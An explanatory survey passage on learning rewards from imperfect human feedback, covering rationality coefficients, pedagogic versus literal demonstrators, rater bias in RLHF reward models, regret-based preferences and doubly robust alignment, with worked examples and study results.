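An error-prone person choosing from the whole buffet often takes one of the eight other dishes, which reveals nothing about their favourite. The comparison removes those dishes. However, a reliable person usually picks their favourite from the whole buffet, and the comparison leaves it out half the time.

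A learner that can choose what to ask for therefore needs β both to select the question and to interpret the answer. In one simulation, people were very reliable in comparisons (β = 10) and erratic in demonstrations (β = 0.1), and using the correct values to select questions was particularly important. In another, demonstrations were the most reliable kind of feedback, and the learner assumed β = 10 when the true values were between 0.1 and 1. In that case, using the correct values to interpret the answers mattered more.

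#### Seven people on a slippery grid

Ghosal and colleagues then tried the method with seven people, aged 21 to 58. The screen showed how many points each colour was worth, so the researchers knew the reward. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult. The game advanced six times a second, and the participant's marker kept sliding in the same direction unless they pressed a key. Comparisons had no time limit.

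For each participant, the learner fitted β using four of the rewards and then inferred the fifth, which gave 35 tests in total. For demonstrations, fitting β gave significantly better results than assuming β = 1 (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The clearest improvement came when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001).

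Each person took five tests, so the 35 results are not independent, and p-values that treat them as independent would overstate the evidence. Much of what β measured was probably the difficulty of the controls. The study supports estimating how error-prone people are when giving each kind of feedback, but it didn't test whether modelling a specific bias would have worked better.

Fitting β this way also requires people to pursue a reward that the researchers give them. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult outside a game, and they leave methods without this requirement to future work.

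### People who may be teaching

Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may try to teach it instead of just doing the task. Suppose a robot knows that people are allowed to walk on the pavement but doesn't know whether they are allowed to walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere might be equally likely to take either route, but a person who is teaching would cross the grass to show that it is allowed.

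Milli and Dragan (2019) use this example in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* to ask whether a robot should assume that a person is teaching or simply acting. If the robot starts with even odds and sees the person stay on the pavement, it gives a probability of 0.67 that grass is forbidden if it assumes the person is simply acting, and becomes certain if it assumes the person is teaching. That certainty may be false if the person was just acting. If the person was teaching and the robot assumed they were just acting, its conclusion is correct but too weak.

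Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry is general. A robot that wrongly assumes teaching never does better than one that wrongly assumes ordinary behaviour, and may do worse. The proof requires only that each robot responds as well as possible to the person it assumes, and that people who teach help the robot that assumes ordinary behaviour at least as much as people who don't. So assuming ordinary behaviour has the better worst case. The theorem doesn't give the size of the difference, and assuming teaching could still be better on average if nearly everyone teaches.

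#### Sixty people and eight possible rewards

To test this, Milli and Dragan used data Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people on Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks. Participants moved around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty per tile, giving eight possible reward functions. The experimenters chose which colours carried the penalty, so they knew the true reward function.

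Participants earned two cents per point. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group were told that someone else would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would also receive the points this person earned. People in this teaching group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to walk in loops over safe tiles.

The learner had to identify which of the eight rewards was correct. As the theorem predicts, it was significantly less accurate when it wrongly assumed that people were teaching than when it wrongly assumed that they were behaving ordinarily. More surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the learner was slightly more accurate if it assumed ordinary behaviour than if it assumed teaching, although this difference was not significant.

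This learner was also more accurate with the teaching group than with the other group. The teaching group took less direct routes, which revealed more even to a learner that did not model the teaching. This result gives some support, from human participants, to the idea that the most efficient behaviour is not always the most informative. But it is weak evidence about biases, because these participants took less efficient routes on purpose and were paid for the other player's success.

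The teaching model failed partly because people varied. It described 70% of the teaching group better than the ordinary model did, but the ordinary model was better for the other 30%. In simulations with this mixture of people, the accuracy of the learner that assumed teaching fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the other learner's accuracy hardly changed. The learner that assumed teaching was still the more accurate of the two, so real people must also have differed from the teaching model in other ways.

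#### Why better predictions can give worse inferences

Milli and Dragan next tried a model in which people follow the teaching strategy at some steps and act normally at others. An even mixture predicted the teaching group's behaviour far better than either strategy alone, but the inferred rewards were no more accurate.

A model can predict behaviour well by capturing details unrelated to the reward. In the street example, suppose the person walks on the left side of the street 99% of the time, whatever they want for lunch. One model predicts this habit correctly but treats the donut and the café as equally likely for every θ. Another gives the correct lunch probabilities but treats left and right as equally likely. The average negative log probability of the person's actions is 0.75 under the first model and 1.20 under the second, so the first predicts better. Yet we can infer nothing about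 θ with the first model, while with the second we can infer θ as well as with any model.

Milli and Dragan use nine observations of people with two possible rewards to prove that a model can predict behaviour better but infer rewards worse. A model that matches the observed frequencies exactly makes the data four times as likely as a rival model does. But when the two models are used to infer the rewards, the rival gives the correct answers a higher joint probability, 0.148 compared with 0.125. This result depends on an inaccurate prior, which treats the two rewards as equally likely when one occurs twice as often in the data. With an accurate prior, the exact model would give the correct answers the higher probability, 0.148 compared with 0.128. The street example doesn't need an inaccurate prior, because both of its models are wrong about something.

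### Asking about what a demonstrator neglected

In the 2026 study *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a robot arm asks people to demonstrate a task again while paying attention to the features it is unsure about. The arm should carry a cup of coffee across a table while keeping the cup upright, staying close to the table, and avoiding a laptop and a person.

The robot measures how much each of these features varies across a person's demonstrations. If the cup is upright every time, the person was probably paying attention to its angle, but if the distance from the laptop varies widely, they probably weren't paying attention to that. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the robot compares each variance with those from simulated people who either attended to the feature or ignored it. It then asks about the features the person seems to have ignored.

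The robot uses separate rationality coefficients for the original and new demonstrations because people attend to different features in each. Otherwise, if a person let the cup tilt while showing how to avoid the laptop, the robot might conclude that tilting doesn't matter.

In simulations with ten original demonstrations and up to five new ones, this method recovered the reward better than asking about random features. The simulated people ignored the neglected features completely, so they probably matched the robot's model more closely than real people would.

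Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand in a study. The researchers told them all four objectives, which had equal weight in the true reward. Each participant gave demonstrations under three conditions, in which the robot simply asked for a demonstration, first showed how it would do the task, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers chose this feature in advance, so the robot did not have to detect it. They combined each participant's demonstrations with a fixed set of original ones and measured how much the robot's behaviour improved, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst available movements.

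| What the robot did | Rationality coefficients | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Simply asked | Same for both sets | −0.018 |
| Showed its own attempt | Same for both sets | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | Same for both sets | −0.017 |
| Named the feature | Separate for each set | +0.021 |

Naming the feature helped only together with the separate coefficients. With the same coefficients for both sets, the new demonstrations made the robot's behaviour slightly worse in every condition. When the researchers used separate coefficients in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer significant. So most of the measured benefit came from the human model. The last two rows use the same demonstrations from the same people, so comparing them directly tests how much the model matters, although the effect is small.

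Participants changed their behaviour when the robot named a feature, but not always in line with the model's assumptions. When the robot asked about the distance from the person, the other features varied more, as expected. The standard deviation of the distance from the laptop, for example, was 3.4 times as large as when the robot simply asked for a demonstration. But the standard deviation of the distance from the person also rose, from 0.022 to 0.099. The researchers think that some participants demonstrated a safe working distance while others stayed as far away as possible. Under the detection method, this extra variation would wrongly count as a sign that people were not paying attention to that feature.

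### Asking people to be short-sighted

No published trial appears to have tested Chan and colleagues' proposal to ask people for myopic demonstrations. A test would need to compare biased people with less biased ones and give the learner a suitable model of each. None of the studies above does this. They mostly compare different human models for the same behaviour.

Such a test could borrow from the existing studies. The same people would pursue assigned rewards, sometimes planning normally and sometimes short-sightedly. The learner would use some of the rewards to fit a separate human model to each way of planning, then infer the remaining rewards. If the proposal is right, the log loss would be lower for the short-sighted demonstrations than for the normal ones.

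It is hard to make people short-sighted in a controlled way. The planning horizons in the driving simulation may have differed by less than half a second, and nobody could follow an instruction that precise. The coffee-cup study also shows that people can interpret even a simple request in opposite ways. Experimenters could instead show people only the nearest part of the road or grid, so that they can't plan beyond it. But someone who can't see what is ahead may slow down out of caution, whereas a myopic person would carry on as if nothing were there.

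## Biased comparisons in the training of language models

Language-model developers also infer a reward from what people choose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer fits a reward model to these choices, then trains the language model to write answers that score highly on it. If the raters share a bias, the reward model can learn it as if it were part of what people want.

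### From choices to a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, r. The network's weights play the role of θ. With only two options, the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(answer 1 chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. The developer adjusts the weights to minimise the average of −log P over the choices the raters made.

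Developers typically use one β for every rater and every question. A fixed β allows for mistakes, but it assumes that raters pick the better answer more often than not. Suppose a bias leads three raters in four to pick the worse answer. The fitted reward is then higher for the worse answer by log 3 / β, which is 1.10 if β = 1 and 11 if β = 0.1. No positive β gives the better answer the higher reward. The next stage of training pushes the language model towards whichever answer has the higher reward, so the model can end up giving the worse answer almost every time, even though only 75% of raters preferred it.

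The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common biases among raters, preferences for longer answers and for fluent but wrong answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues examined two real datasets and found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions instead of averaging out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Working conditions may also shift raters' choices, although *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) presents this only as a plausible and testable source of bias.

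### Lowering β for suspect choices

Ghosal and colleagues fitted one β to each type of feedback. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead set a separate β for each choice. A second language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The formula for β is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(c − D)))

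Here c is a threshold for D, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises past it. In the main experiment, k was 30 and c was 0.4, so a choice with D = 0.2 has a β of 0.998 and one with D = 0.6 has a β of 0.002.

One of the biases is the conjunction fallacy. Told that Linda is outspoken and was a student activist, most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who makes this mistake gets a low β, and one who avoids it gets a high β, even though the question makes it tempting.

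Horter and colleagues used two existing sets of questions designed to expose such biases. The larger has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They reduced each question to a choice between a sound answer and a biased one, and generated the raters' choices themselves. In the main experiment, they labelled each question four times, marking the biased answer as better three times and the sound answer once. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open language model, and counted how often the trained language model gave the sound answer on 2,900 new questions.

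| Sound labels : biased labels | Fixed β = 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 : 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 : 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The model scored 42.4% before any of this training. Other fixed values of β and randomly chosen values did about as badly as β = 1 when there were three biased labels for every sound one.

A separate β for each choice can succeed where a fixed β can't, as a single question with three biased labels and one sound label shows. When the two answers have equal rewards, each label pulls the reward towards its own answer in proportion to its β. The sound answer therefore ends up with the higher reward if its label's β is more than three times that of each biased label. With k = 30 and c = 0.4, even judge's scores as close as 0.36 for the sound answer and 0.44 for the biased one meet this condition.

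The same calculation explains a result on the smaller dataset of 205 questions. When β depended only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β (9.9%), because the majority still determines the result when β is lowered equally for all four labels. When β depended on the chosen answer, accuracy was 54.6%.

The method also raised the accuracy of a second language model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, fell by half a percentage point, which was not significant. On the smaller dataset, the main version of the method beat the untuned model by 8.3 points, but there were only 21 test questions, so this could be chance.

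### How much the judge contributes

The untuned model is a weak baseline, because each question offers two answers and guessing would score 50%. Training also gave the model a bonus for answering in the required format, which may account for part of its improvement. The balanced dataset offers a better comparison, since training with the fixed β did about as well as guessing there, and using the judge's scores added 35 points.

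Most of this success depends on how often the judge correctly identifies the biased answer. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by 1 point or less for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time. The overall 67.6% therefore mostly averages large gains on some biases with almost none on others.

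On the larger dataset, the judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which for some biases tended to pick the wrong answer as the biased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias, 580 in all, to find those biases and reverse the judge's scores on them. They also chose k and c by how well the resulting values of β separated sound labels from biased ones on a validation set. A developer could label 20 examples per bias, but would first have to know which biases to look for and which answers are sound.

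Every question in the main experiment came with labels for both answers. If the judge gives one a β near 1 and the other a β near 0, only the judge's own choice remains. Horter and colleagues don't report a comparison with a reward model trained directly on the judge's choices, so it is unclear how much the simulated raters contributed.

Lowering β also can't reverse a label. If bias leads every rater to choose the wrong answer to some question, their labels are evidence for that answer even when β is tiny, and the reward model can get the question right only by generalising from other questions.

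Horter and colleagues found that a poor judge did no harm, but accuracy was already only 1.8% with a fixed β, so it could hardly have fallen further. They also added noise to the judge's scores until it was right only 57% of the time. The average benefit to β where the judge was right was still 1.12 times the average damage where it was wrong. However, this test recalculated β without training new models, and a small average advantage does not guarantee that one sound label will outweigh three biased ones.

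The experiment leaves out the hardest part of the problem because its dataset defines the sound answer in advance. When a real rater prefers a longer answer, the judge would have to decide whether the rater is biased towards length or wants the detail. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the judge can't tell which from the rater's choices alone. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism, and limit the method to biases that psychologists have long studied.

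#### What a model of the bias could add

With a low β, the learner treats a suspect choice as nearly random and learns almost nothing from it. With a correct model of the bias, it could still learn from that choice. For example, suppose β = 1 and a bias adds 2 to the log odds of choosing the worse answer. If three in four raters choose that answer, the log odds are 1.10, so without the bias they would have been −0.90. The learner can therefore infer from the biased choices that the other answer's reward is higher by 0.90.

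The bias could even make choices more informative. If one answer is better by 4, unbiased raters choose it 98% of the time, and it is hard to tell from their choices whether the difference is 4 or 5. The same bias would lower this to 88%, and each choice would then carry about six times as much information about the size of the difference. But the learner would need to know how strong the bias is. If the bias added only 1 to the log odds in the first example, the answer that three in four raters chose would really be slightly better.

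Horter and colleagues' experiment is therefore evidence that a learner can be made more robust to biased choices, but it doesn't test whether biased choices can reveal more than unbiased ones.

### Regret or summed reward

Even an unbiased rater's choice is ambiguous when the options are short clips of behaviour, called *segments*. Most methods assume that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people prefer the segment with less *regret*, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour. Writing V\* and Q\* for the best attainable values of a state and of an action,

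regret = Σₜ [ V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

In the original street example, suppose the café is worth 6. One clip shows someone taking the donut, and another shows someone walking to the corner. The donut clip contains a reward of 4 and the walking clip contains none, so a Boltzmann-rational rater who sums rewards prefers the donut clip 98% of the time. But walking on is worth 5.4, so taking the donut has a regret of 1.4 and walking has none. A rater who judges by regret prefers the walking clip 80% of the time.

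Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 choices by 50 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants learned the rewards in a delivery game and then compared pairs of short routes. In the game, a van earns 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and is penalised for each move. The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average negative log probability of 0.57, against 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the route that left the van in a better position.

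Regret described people's choices better than summed reward did, but neither model predicted them closely. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the actual choices was 0.57 for regret and 0.54 for summed reward. With roughly 20 to 90 choices to learn from, the learner that assumed regret found a near-optimal route more often than the one that assumed summed reward, but with about 180 or more, both always found one.

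Knox and colleagues also proved that a learner can infer more from choices based on regret than from choices based on summed reward. Suppose a safe action pays 0 and a gamble has equal chances of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking, but wouldn't be if the prize were 9. Someone who always prefers the larger sum ranks winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing with either prize, so the learner can't tell from their choices whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who judges by regret prefers the gamble if the prize is 11 and the safe action if it is 9, whether the clip they see shows the gamble winning or losing. If the person comparing sums made random errors, the learner could recover the prize from their choices too, as in the one-state problem.

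### Mistaking one kind of comparison for the other

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyses what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward. The learner infers each action's *optimal advantage*, which is the negative of its regret, and treats this as the reward. In the street example, it learns that walking is worth 1.4 more than the donut.

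This mistake can be harmless in the environment where people made the comparisons. The advantage differs from the true reward only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which leave the ranking of policies unchanged there. But the reward inferred for the walk includes the café's value. If the café closed, the learner would still rate walking above the donut, even though the donut would then be better under the true reward.

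A second problem arises in tasks that can end early. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length, so the data can't determine that amount. If the true reward for each step towards a goal is −1 and the learner infers +1 instead, its best plan is to never reach the goal. When choices are based on regret, a perfectly learned advantage avoids this because the best action in every state has an advantage of exactly 0, but small errors in the learned advantage bring the problem back.

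Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned advantage as a reward with taking the action that has the highest advantage. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those 75, they had correctly predicted which approach would do better, based on whether the agent could gain reward by looping. Adding comparisons that include steps after the task has ended, each worth 0, reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

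When raters judge single answers, it matters less whether their scores are rewards or advantages, because developers train the model to give the highest-scoring answer either way. The difference matters when a developer adds up scores over a conversation with several turns, because an advantage, unlike a reward, already includes the rater's view of where the conversation is heading.

Comparing complete episodes is one way to avoid the ambiguity. If two episodes start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance, the two models predict the same choices. For this reason, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask for comparisons of whole trajectories. How people judge shorter segments is still an open question. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two, in which people consider what will happen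 after the segment under the policy they are evaluating rather than the best possible policy.

### Training people to fit the model

A designer can try to change how people answer instead of improving the human model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game. They showed people each segment's summed reward or regret, taught them to judge by one of the two, or only reworded the question. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the intended rule.

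| Intervention | Intended rule | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Summed reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the number | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | Summed reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Teaching the rule | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teaching, then a new game | Summed reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Teaching, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
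| Rewording the question | Summed reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the number requires already knowing the reward, so that experiment only demonstrates that people can be influenced. It had about 40 people in each group. The other experiments had nine or ten in each group, and each person made about 50 choices. All the increases in the table were statistically significant, although the tests treated choices by the same person as independent.

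The control groups matched regret more often than summed reward in every experiment, which agrees with the 2022 study. People taught regret also agreed more with their rule, rating their agreement after the training at 6.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.2 for people taught summed reward. In the new game, however, people taught regret found it harder to concentrate, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that calculating regret had tired them.

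The reworded questions were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to make people consider both a path's rewards and its end point moved their answers significantly towards regret instead.

Better agreement with the model did not always produce a better reward. People taught to sum rewards followed the rule much more closely, but the learner that assumed this rule rarely found near-optimal behaviour from their choices. The undetermined constant is probably the reason, since adding 50 artificial comparisons in which one route reached the goal early improved the results. In the new game, the inferred reward improved even for the group taught regret, whose answers had not moved towards that rule. With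 ten people per group, some of these differences may be due to chance.

Teaching people to sum rewards is close to Chan and colleagues' proposal to ask for myopic behaviour, because it tells people to ignore everything after the segment ends. The experiment shows that people can learn to judge short-sightedly, at least in a simple game, but it doesn't show that these judgements are more informative. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting judgements based on regret as well as on summed reward. In a lottery, for example, judgements based on regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake, in addition to what summed reward shows, which is that winning is better than losing.

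### When the preference model may be wrong

Another approach uses raters' actual choices to correct the predictions of a preference model, in case the model is wrong. A preference model predicts the probability that raters will prefer one answer to another. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use this approach to estimate how often raters would prefer a new language model's answers to those of the *reference policy*, the model that wrote the answers in the dataset. Their method also uses an estimate of how often the reference policy writes each answer.

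The method starts from the preference model's prediction. It then takes the difference between each recorded choice and the predicted probability, and weights that difference by how much more often the new model generates an answer than the reference policy does.

Suppose the reference policy writes answers A and B equally often, raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, and the new model always writes A. The new model should win 60% of comparisons, counting two copies of A as an even chance. A preference model that wrongly predicts 50% for every pair gives an estimate of 50%. The correction weights each answer by how often the new model writes it relative to the reference policy, which is 2 for A and 0 for B. This adds 10 percentage points and brings the estimate to the correct 60%.

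If the learner wrongly thinks the reference policy writes A 80% of the time, the correction is too small and the estimate is 0.5625. The remaining error of 0.0375 is the preference model's original error (0.10) multiplied by the relative error in the weight on A (37.5%). With a correct preference model, the differences average to zero, and the estimate is 0.60 regardless of what the learner believes about the reference policy.

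Xu, Ye and colleagues prove that this holds in general. As the number of comparisons grows, the mean squared error of the estimate goes to zero if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. The theorem requires *coverage*, meaning that the new model's probability of writing any answer is at most a fixed multiple of the probability under both the true reference policy and its estimate. If the preference model and the reference policy are both wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of their errors.

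A second theorem covers training, in which the method searches a limited class of policies for the one that raters would prefer most often to the reference policy. As the data grow, the gap in performance between the policy it finds and the best one in the class shrinks to zero if at least one component is correct, coverage holds for every policy in the class, the class is not too complex, and the penalty for departing from the reference policy also shrinks to zero.

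When the Bradley–Terry model holds and the class contains the best policy, a similar bound applies to the true reward. It contains the error in the estimated reward multiplied by the error in the reference policy, whereas the bound for the standard method contains only the reward error. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the new method does better in any particular case.

If a developer's own model wrote all the answers in the dataset, the developer knows the reference policy exactly, so the guarantee can hold even with a poor preference model. When the answers come from several models, as in many datasets, the developer has to estimate the mixture. The practical version of the method also caps the weights to keep training stable, and the theorems don't cover this.

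Xu, Ye and colleagues tested the estimate on artificial film reviews, for which they knew the true preferences. The error became small as the data grew when one component was wrong, but hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons when both were wrong. In a summarisation task, a language-model judge preferred the method's summaries to those of seven competing methods between 57.5% and 98.5% of the time.

The guarantee concerns the choices raters actually make, including biased ones. If raters prefer long answers because length looks like effort, a correct preference model includes that preference, and so do the recorded choices used to correct a wrong model. With enough data, the method would find the policy whose answers these raters choose most often, even if they choose some of those answers because they mistake length for quality.
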